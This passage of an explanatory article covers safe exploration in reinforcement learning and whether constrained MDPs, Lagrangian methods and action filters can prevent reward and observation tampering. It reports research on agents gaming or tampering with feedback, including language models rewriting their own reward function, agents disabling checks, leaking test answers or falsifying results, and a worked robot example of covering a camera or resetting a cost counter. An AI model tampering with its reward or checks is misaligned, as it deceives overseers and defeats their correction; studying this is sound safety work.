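# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and whether it can prevent reward and observation tampering

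## What are safe exploration and tampering?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring its actions with a number called the reward. Safe exploration is the study of how to keep the agent from doing damage while it is still learning. Tampering occurs when the agent interferes with whatever produces its reward, so that the reward rises without the job getting done. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed the two under separate headings in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that unsafe exploration can happen even when the designers have specified the right objective, because the agent acts before it knows enough. They treated tampering as a form of reward hacking, in which the objective, or the device that computes it, lets the agent score well in a way nobody wanted.

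### Learning by trial and error

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time passes in steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$ and the agent chooses an action $a$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of every possible next state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$ gives the score. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's goal is the policy with the largest expected total reward,

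$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (For tasks with a fixed number of steps one can leave it out and simply add the rewards up.)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. What the state must include depends on the task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it may be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that for an agent acting in the wider world, it may have to be the state of the whole universe. They accept most of the model's assumptions, such as distinct time steps and transition probabilities that stay the same over time, but they question whether a designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the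 most reward amounts to doing the task.

At the start, the agent usually knows little about the transitions or rewards and has to learn about them by acting, which is called exploration. One common method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Another, R-max, treats every untried action as if it were good. Neither method accounts for danger, as Amodei and colleagues noted. This hardly matters in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a low score, but a robot helicopter that takes random actions will eventually crash.

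### Exploring safely

A simple fix for the helicopter is to program it to override its policy whenever it gets too close to the ground and spin up its propellers until it has gained height. Amodei and colleagues thought this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. An agent that runs a power grid meets neither condition. Most research on safe exploration tries to relax the first condition or to replace the hand-written override with something more general, but the second condition matters more for tampering.

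*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) defines safe exploration as learning in which the agent may perform poorly but must stay safe in every episode. An episode is one run from a starting state until someone resets the system. Staying safe usually means keeping a second signal, called the cost, within a limit. The cost is separate from the reward, and in the simplest case it equals 1 when an unsafe event happens and 0 otherwise. A method that crashes ten helicopters while learning to fly flawlessly therefore fails to meet this definition.

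Researchers disagree about how strict the safety requirement should be. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) use the example of a rover collecting rock samples on Mars. They object that most existing guarantees hold only after learning has finished, or only on average, which isn't enough when a single mistake can wreck the rover. They want safety with high probability at every step. Their rover starts in an area known to be safe, takes noisy measurements of a safety function $g$, and enters a new state only if the measurements so far make it very likely that $g(s)$ is at or above a threshold $h$ and that the rover can get back out. In tests on synthetic grids and real Martian terrain data, the rover never broke the safety constraint.

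The rover has to discover where the dangerous ground is, but its designers have already defined "dangerous" by choosing what $g$ measures and where to set $h$. This division of labour recurs across the field, and it is sensible enough when the danger is a steep slope.

### True reward and observed reward

Tampering only makes sense if we distinguish the true reward, which is the score the designer wants maximised, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) connects them with a corruption function $C_s$ that takes the true reward in state $s$ and returns the observed one. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. $C_s$ turns every true reward in the shower into 1, the maximum, but leaves the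 reward unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works.

This is worse than ordinary noise. A sensor that errs at random in both directions gives the right answer on average, and most learning algorithms cope with it. The shower gives the same wrong answer every time, and an agent that maximises observed reward will head for the shower. (If the corruption can take any form whatever, Everitt and colleagues proved, no agent can reliably learn what the true reward is.)

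The reward channel consists of the sensors, code, storage, and any human raters that produce or carry the observed reward. An agent tampers when it influences this channel or its inputs so that observed reward stops tracking true reward.

### Two kinds of tampering, and one thing that is neither

Everitt and colleagues (2021) classify tampering by which part of the process the agent interferes with. One kind is tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a score. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. After that, the old function can no longer penalise anything, including the act of replacing it.

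The other kind of tampering, which we can call observation tampering, leaves the reward function's program alone and corrupts its inputs. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination, and stop driving. The reward function still rewards arrival, as its designers intended, but its information about the car's position is false.

The boundary of observation tampering is less clear than the example suggests. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, and this is normally acceptable. Everitt and colleagues therefore define observation tampering as the agent pushing the relation between observations and task-relevant facts outside an intended range of variation. They define reward function tampering similarly, as causing the failure of a condition the designer relies on, such as the agent leaving the code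 alone. Because both definitions depend on what someone intended, a standard MDP does not contain enough information to determine whether an action is tampering, as they say of reward functions. Someone has to add which parts of the world count as the reward function and which conditions the designer was relying on.

Gaming is a separate problem from tampering, though the two are related. In a boat-racing game described in the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score but lost every race. The designers had based the score on hitting targets, when they wanted the agent to win races. The reward channel was working correctly, and the agent had not interfered with anything.

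In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call feedback *accurate* if what the designer supplies represents what the designer wants, and *secure* if it reaches the agent unaltered. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, while tampering exploits insecure feedback. The two can overlap, since Everitt and colleagues describe observation tampering as a special variety of gaming in which a doctored input fools the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, and it also calls the boundary between its classes fuzzy. Its distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. Designers fix a flawed signal by rewriting the reward, but they usually repair an under-constrained environment by fixing the bug or enforcing a constraint that had been left implicit. Safe exploration methods enforce constraints, so it is reasonable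 to look to them for help with tampering, but much less reasonable to expect them to repair a badly written reward.

### Feedback that the agent can alter

Kumar and colleagues also supplied a notation, the corrupt-feedback MDP, that makes the security of feedback explicit. In this version of an ordinary MDP, the reward function represents the true reward, and the agent receives information about that reward in a different way. One step works as follows.

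1. In state $S_t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$ to whoever or whatever provides feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is just the action: "how good was this?"
2. The provider works out the true feedback $D_{t+1}$ from the state and the query. In the ordinary case this is the true reward $r(S_t, A_t)$, but it could equally be a demonstration or a piece of advice.
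3. The agent receives $c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$, where $c$ is the corruption function. (The letter stands for corruption here and has nothing to do with cost.)

The first argument of $c$ is $S_{t+1}$, the state *after* the action. An action can therefore affect the feedback by changing the state, which determines how $c$ converts the true feedback into what the agent observes. One function covers both kinds of tampering because Kumar and colleagues see no difference between altering the program that computes the feedback and altering its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same numbers.

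The secure feedback assumption is that no action of the agent can alter its feedback, so $c(s, k, D) = D$ for every state $s$, query $k$ and true feedback $D$. Anyone who trains an agent in an ordinary MDP makes this assumption, usually without mentioning it. It is close to true in a simulated game, because the reward is sent outside the simulated world, where the agent's actions cannot affect it. It seems much less plausible for a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings, because the user is part of the world in which the assistant acts. An assistant that gets the user addicted to games may earn better ratings because the user has become easier to please. Kumar and colleagues built their simulation platform, REALab, without this assumption.

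Safe exploration relies on the same assumption. Murali and colleagues allow noise in the rover's measurements of reward and safety, but the noise must average out to zero at every location, so no place on their Mars can consistently skew the readings as the shower does. Yet an agent may discover tampering through exploration. A random action can knock a sensor, and when one high-level action triggers a long series of smaller ones, a single exploratory choice may disturb a mechanism that seemed out of reach.

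Ring and Orseau raised this worry in 2011 in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward, before they reach it. They argued that a reinforcement-learning agent will set its reward to the maximum of 1 once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2 - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects if it doesn't use the box.

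Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that is now out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and the training curriculum may have no natural counterpart, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists cases in which agents switched off checks in code, leaked the answers to a test or falsified intermediate results. It adds that an agent that modifies its own software can carry such changes forward from one version to the next.

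Small agents also tamper if they are given the means. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used a grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key and open a door, and part of the reward comes from relieving simulated needs. When the agents had an extra action for tampering, they picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. All of them used the tamper action, but this alone is weak evidence, because an agent acting at random would use it about 91 times in a full episode. The low rate of door opening is better evidence. The agents kept their needs low almost throughout but collected less than half the total reward of the best runs that solved the task, so they had not found the highest-reward policy.

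### A sorting robot

A small example lets us compare methods with numbers. A robot sorts parcels in a warehouse for 20 steps and chooses one action per step. A program counts the sorted parcels from camera images, and this count is the robot's observed reward. At each step, the robot can take the long way round and sort one parcel, cut across a wet floor and sort two, or cover the camera for that step and sort none. If it covers the camera, the program misreads the dark image as ten parcels.

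| Action in one step | Observed reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by the long route | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort across the wet floor | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cover the counting camera | 10 | 0 | none listed |

The designers gave each crossing of the wet floor a cost of 1, but did not consider that the camera could be covered. Covering it is observation tampering because the counting program stays intact while the corruption function turns a true feedback of 0 into an observed 10. For the other two actions, the function returns the true feedback.

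Wendl and colleagues hold that keeping the cost separate from the reward prevents reward hacking, because the agent can no longer exploit the reward function while behaving harmfully. This argument could apply to the wet floor, where a cost marks the harm, but no cost marks the harm of covering the camera. Can the methods that keep a learning agent off the wet floor also keep it from covering the camera, and what would the designers have to know or build first?

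## How does a constrained MDP limit what an agent does while it learns?

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function and a limit on the total cost. For a single cost $c(s,a)$ and limit $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that respects all of them is called feasible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field.

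A constrained MDP defines which policies count as solutions. As Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it doesn't specify how an agent can find one without breaking the limit while it learns. What happens during learning therefore depends on the algorithm, and the algorithms differ a good deal.

### The sorting robot with the camera out of reach

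Suppose the designers mount the camera where the robot cannot touch it, which leaves only the long route and the wet floor. They allow an expected cost of $d = 5$ per 20-step shift. A robot that crosses the wet floor $k$ times per shift on average sorts $20 + k$ parcels at a cost of $k$. Its best choice within the limit is $k = 5$, which means five wet-floor steps and fifteen long-route steps on average, for a reward of $5 \times 2 + 15 \times 1 = 25$.

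Several policies achieve this. The robot could cross on exactly five steps of every shift, or cross with probability 1/4 at each step. It could also choose at random at the start of each shift, crossing on all 20 steps with probability 1/4 and on none otherwise. All three policies have an expected cost of 5 and an expected reward of 25.

A robot that doesn't track time has to randomise, because repeating one action gives either 0 crossings or 20. For discounted problems with $M$ constraints, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises.

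If the designers know the transition probabilities and there are few states, they can compute the optimal policy by linear programming. The unknowns are how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it needs another method.

### Putting a price on cost

The most common method moves the constraint into the objective:

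$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price per unit of cost. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate $J_c$.
2. Raise or lower the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha (J_c - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.

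For the robot, a crossing is now worth $2 - \lambda$ and the long route is worth 1, so it should always cross when $\lambda < 1$ and never cross when $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the two actions are worth the same, so the mixture with five crossings is as good as any other. The largest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any policy can reach is $40 - 15\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $20 + 5\lambda$ when it is above. This value is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals the constrained optimum of 25, which confirms that 1 is the right multiplier. Here the multiplier is the number of extra parcels the robot would gain from one more permitted crossing.

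The example shows why a designer cannot simply subtract a fixed penalty. A penalty of 0.9 gives 20 crossings and a penalty of 1.1 gives none. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem with a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues consider this a main argument for constraints, since a designer can state a limit in advance but can't work out the matching penalty without running the training.

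A fixed penalty can still work if someone finds the right value. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) reports that a well-chosen penalty taught a humanoid robot to squat about as well as the paper's constrained method did, but that the right value depends heavily on the task.

### Why the cost overshoots

In the robot example, suppose the penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha = 0.03$, and the robot learns the best policy for the current penalty in every round. At penalties of 0, 0.45 and 0.90, it crosses 20 times per shift. The penalty then rises to 1.35 and the crossings stop. It falls by 0.15 a round, through 1.20 and 1.05, until it is back at 0.90 and the robot crosses 20 times again. From then on, every fourth policy makes four times as many crossings as the limit allows and the other three make none, so the average over the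 cycle is exactly the limit of 5.

Real agents change their policies gradually, which smooths the swings without removing them. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the remaining swings to the usual update, which makes $\lambda$ a running sum of past excesses. As a result, $\lambda$ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only once the cost has come back down. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to oscillate when badly tuned. The proofs that the method eventually converges also require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy, which makes matters worse. An agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

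Stooke and colleagues added two terms, which turns the update into the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule familiar from industrial controllers:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of excesses, never allowed below zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term lowers the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost falls, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. The integral term is still needed because without it the cost could settle slightly above $d$.

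In most of the simulated robot tasks tested, the ordinary Lagrangian method overshot or oscillated, and the proportional term damped this. Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillation, but then $\lambda$ swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The improvement may depend on the task, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after much tuning.

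### Constrained policy optimization and its bound

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO), which computes a new Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, at every update instead of carrying one over from the previous update.

1. Collect episodes with the current policy.
2. Use them to predict how the reward and cost would change under slightly different policies.
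3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most $d$ and an average divergence of at most $\delta$ from the current policy. (The divergence measures how much the probabilities of actions have changed.)
4. If no such policy exists, take a step that only lowers the cost.

The third step works because old data predict the behaviour of similar policies fairly well. For an exact solution of that step, Achiam and colleagues proved

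$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old.

This guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the constraint after every update, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound lets the discounted cost exceed its limit by about 1,400, although an agent that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step can never accumulate more than 100. The bound therefore rules out nothing at these values. It explains why small steps are safer than large ones, but a designer could hardly use it as a safety margin. It also covers only the expected cost, and it assumes the exact update, whereas the practical algorithm relies on approximations and samples.

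CPO did better in practice than its bound guarantees, holding the average cost close to the limit on simulated running and gathering tasks where a Lagrangian method over- and undercorrected. Lagrangian methods did better on later, harder tests. According to *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), these later results prompted the work on PID control.

A third approach keeps the learner away from the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the objective. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, so a policy that starts safe stays within the limit if each update is small enough. It is difficult to choose a step size that is small enough to keep the policy safe but large enough for the agent to learn.

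### Average, probability, every step

The robot that makes a random choice at the start of its shift meets its limit but still crosses the wet floor 20 times on some days. Designers who want to prevent such days need a different kind of limit.

| Limit on | Condition | What it allows in a single episode |
|---|---|---|
| The average | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | Any cost, if other episodes are cheap enough |
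| The probability | $P(\sum_t c_t > C) \le p$ | A total above $C$, in at most a fraction $p$ of episodes |
| Every step | $c_t \le d_{\text{step}}$ at all $t$ | No step above the limit |

Suppose the designers allow at most a 5% chance of more than eight crossings in a shift. A robot that always crosses five times meets this limit. One that crosses with probability 1/4 at each step also meets it, since its chance of exceeding eight crossings is 4.1%. The gambler's chance is 25%, so it fails. If the designers instead forbid any cost at any step, the robot can only take the long route, and its reward drops to 20.

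A constraint can also lower a trained agent's average safety cost without making its worst episodes safer. In one simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, PID control reduced the average safety cost during training from about 20 to 14, but the worst 1% of episodes had a safety cost of at least 83, compared with 68 for an agent trained without a constraint.

A tight enough average limit can stand in for a probability limit. Mestres and colleagues rely on the chance of at least one unsafe step never exceeding the expected number of unsafe steps. If the designers want at most a 5% chance of any unsafe step, they can set the average limit to $d = 0.05$. This is stricter than necessary, because a policy with rare but long violations could meet the 5% target and still exceed the average limit. Mestres and colleagues trained with an average limit anyway, because using the probability limit directly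 tended to stall learning.

The kind of limit doesn't determine whether a method allows violations *during learning*. Average and probability limits permit some unsafe events even when the agent obeys them from the first episode. An every-step limit permits none once the agent obeys it, but the agent may break it many times before then. For example, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the mean cost at every step, so a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one. It still allows violations during exploration and aims only to make their total grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

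### Staying within the limit from the first episode

The strongest recent guarantees start from a policy the designers already know is safe. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs respects the limits. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards it hasn't measured well and pessimistic estimates of costs. It needs a finite set of states and actions, a known policy that stays strictly below the limits, and that policy's costs. If those costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them cautiously and still avoid violations. If the policy is also unknown, some violation occurs, but the total stays below a constant however long training lasts.

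"Zero violation" in results like this one refers to expected cost. The proof in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) makes this easy to see. In the first episode the agent mixes the safe policy, whose expected cost is $\beta$, with an untested one that could cost as much as $L$. If the safe policy has weight $w$ in the mixture, the limit holds as long as

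$$w\,\beta + (1 - w)\,L \le d.$$

For the sorting robot, the safe policy is the long route with $\beta = 0$, and the worst case is $L = 20$. With $d = 5$, a weight of $w = 3/4$ on the safe policy is enough, so the robot may try an unknown policy in one shift out of four. If that policy crosses the wet floor 20 times, the expected cost is still within the limit, even though the cost of that shift exceeds it.

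Wendl and colleagues extend such guarantees to continuous states and to physical hardware. Before each action, their algorithm SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent took this action and then switched to a safe fallback policy. If the sum reaches $d$, the fallback policy takes over at once. They prove that this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. The proof assumes that a safe fallback policy is available, that the dynamics are smooth with known bounds, that the noise is well-behaved, and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. They tested the algorithm by training a small race car on a real track with three obstacles. Over five runs, the car earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and met the constraint throughout.

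Mestres and colleagues make weaker assumptions and prove a weaker guarantee. If the first policy is safe, the excess cost stays below a margin throughout training. The margin shrinks with more sampled episodes and with less bias in the estimates. They trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with the method in simulation, where any unsafe episodes could not hurt anyone, and then ran the finished policies on hardware. They acknowledge that the experiments did not satisfy the theorem's conditions on sample size and step size.

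Some guarantees of zero violation apply only to the final policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show how many episodes an agent needs before it can return a near-optimal policy that respects the limit. The number grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. For the robot, $\zeta$ is 5. If the designers lowered the limit from 5 to 0.5, the bound would rise a hundredfold, so a stricter limit can require many more episodes even when only the final policy has to meet it.

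### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues turned this into a constrained problem in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model.

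As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes, the cost model learns from comparisons to assign the more harmful of two responses a higher cost, and from safe-or-unsafe labels to make the cost positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below $d$, updating the language model and $\lambda$ in turn. A moving average of the cost model's outputs estimates $J_c$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that also take images.

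Because these costs can be negative, nine responses that score $-1$ can offset one that scores $+9$ and keep the average within a limit of $d = 0$. An average limit on a robot's crossings doesn't allow this, because the robot's cost never falls below zero.

The early evidence for the approach is also a little circular. *BeaverTails* (2023) used a Lagrangian method to lower the cost of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, to prompts designed to elicit harm, and measured the improvement with a cost model. The result shows that the optimisation worked, but it would not have revealed an error in the cost model.

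Newer work mostly makes the constraint stricter or applies it at a different stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the constraint on average cost with a high-confidence requirement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The method proposed in that paper leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. All of these methods still need a way to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, which ultimately comes from human labels.

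### The cost signal itself

Every calculation in this section starts from the cost $c$. Liu and colleagues give the agent the cost function. Li and colleagues let it observe noisy costs, but assume that the observations are correct on average for every state and action. This is the secure feedback assumption again, applied to cost instead of reward.

Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, since a designer can get either one wrong. They reply that people can teach cost functions by example, as they do reward functions, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next. This is a fair answer for harms that someone has thought to label, but not for those that nobody has, such as covering the camera. It also assumes that the agent can't alter the cost signal.

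Suppose the sorting robot, with the multiplier at its correct value, $\lambda = 1$, finds a way to reset the counter that logs its crossings without using up a step. The Lagrangian update then receives a cost of 0, which is 5 below the limit, and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.85. From the next round on, the robot crosses the wet floor at every step, and the recorded cost stays at 0.

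## How do safety layers and other action filters correct a single action?

An action filter checks each action before the agent takes it, whereas a constrained MDP limits the expected cost of a whole policy. When the agent proposes an action, the filter predicts the outcome and substitutes a safer action if that outcome would break a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that researchers often use such external mechanisms when a limit must hold at every step, because limits that strict are hard to satisfy through learning.

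### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted to train agents on equipment such as data-centre cooling systems without a single violation, even at the start of training. They assumed that every danger shows up in some measurable quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit $C$. If $c(s)$ is the value of this quantity in state $s$, their model of its next value is

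$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)\cdot a.$$

The action $a$ is a list of numbers, such as motor forces, and $g(s)$ gives how much each one raises the quantity. A small neural network computes $g(s)$ and predicts nothing else about the world. Dalal and colleagues trained it by least squares on logged steps before reinforcement learning began.

The safety layer then looks for the action $a^*$ closest to $a$ whose predicted value is within the limit:

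$$\min_{a^*} \tfrac12\lVert a^* - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s) + g(s)\cdot a^* \le C.$$

If $a$ already satisfies the constraint, it stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where the prediction equals $C$. The boundary is flat because the model is linear in the action, and the shortest path to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, which is the direction of $g$. So $a^* = a - \lambda g$ for some number $\lambda$. Putting this into $c + g\cdot a^* = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

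$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c + g\cdot a - C}{g\cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g.$$

Suppose a robot is 0.2 m along an aisle and must not go past 0.5 m. It proposes $a = (1, 0.4)$, where the numbers are forward and sideways thrust, and the network outputs $g = (0.6, 0)$. The predicted position is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.8$, which is 0.3 m past the limit. This gives $\lambda = 0.3/0.36 \approx 0.83$, and the corrected action is $(1 - 0.83 \times 0.6,\ 0.4) = (0.5, 0.4)$. The layer halves the forward thrust and leaves the sideways thrust unchanged, which brings the predicted position back to the 0.5 m limit.

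With several constraints, the formula still works if at most one of them is active at a time. The layer computes $\lambda$ for each constraint and applies the correction for the one with the largest value. Dalal and colleagues thought the assumption of one active constraint was reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, because usually only the nearest obstacle matters.

The safety layer was tested in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent steered a ball towards a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two it flew a spaceship between walls. With the safety layer, the agent never broke a constraint in any of ten training runs per task. When the agent was instead penalised for coming near a boundary, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at each of the six penalty-zone widths tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned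 to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

The count of zero leaves out the data collection. To train $g$, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent crossed a boundary. On real equipment, they expected a conservative backup controller to take over at that point. They also set the limits a little inside the true boundaries, because a moving spaceship can't stop in one step.

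*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the linear model became less accurate for Ant, a complex simulated robot with highly nonlinear dynamics, and that costs rose significantly. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which applied the layer to simulated driving, notes that a policy starts visiting states unlike those in the old logs as it improves, so its version keeps training the linear model alongside the policy.

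### Looking further than one step

The safety layer checks only the next value. A heavy robot moving fast towards a shelf may pass that check and still be unable to avoid a collision two steps later. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by leaving some slack in the limit. That is enough only if actions have short-lived consequences.

Control barrier functions replace the slack with a condition on how fast the agent may approach danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as all states $x$ in which a smooth function $h(x)$ is at or above zero. The filter permits a control input $u$ only if

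$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all.

If $h$ is the distance to a shelf in metres and the robot directly sets its speed $u$ towards the shelf, then $\dot h = -u$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition becomes $u \le 0.5h$. The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 2 m away, but only up to 0.1 m/s from 20 cm. If the agent proposes a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one, using the same kind of calculation as the safety layer.

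Ames and colleagues prove that a controller obeying this condition keeps the system in the safe set, and drives it back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. The method requires the equations of motion and a function $h$ for which a permitted input exists in every state. The plain distance to the shelf doesn't meet the second requirement for a robot with weak brakes, so $h$ would have to include the stopping distance.

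It is often easier to search for a safe plan than to find such a function. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter that does this at every step:

1. Search for a plan of $N$ actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal, respects every limit on the way, and ends in a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
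2. If such a plan exists, carry out its first action and hold the rest in reserve.
3. If none exists, search for a shorter plan. When the model is exact, the remainder of the previous plan always qualifies, so this search cannot fail.
4. If the plan runs out, the system has reached the safe region, and the simple controller takes over.

When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the limits progressively along the plan and avoids regions where the model is unreliable. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that the system stays safe at all times with a chosen probability, provided that a plan exists at the start and the model's errors are small enough. In simulation, they used the filter while an agent learned to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The agent succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, with no violations. The filter intervened less as the model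 improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), a later paper by the same two researchers, warns that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. It proposes a softened version of the search that always has a solution and steers the system back after a failure.

### Comparing an action with a backup policy

Some filters estimate an action's risk directly with a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the probability of eventual failure after the action. The critic can learn from a signal that records only whether the agent failed, so it needs no measurement such as temperature or distance. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains such a critic to overestimate the risk, but acknowledges that its safety bound does not hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

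Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the proposed action with what a backup policy would do. Their algorithm, SAILR, uses an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of taking action $a$ and following the backup policy $\mu$ from then on. The backup policy takes over when

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

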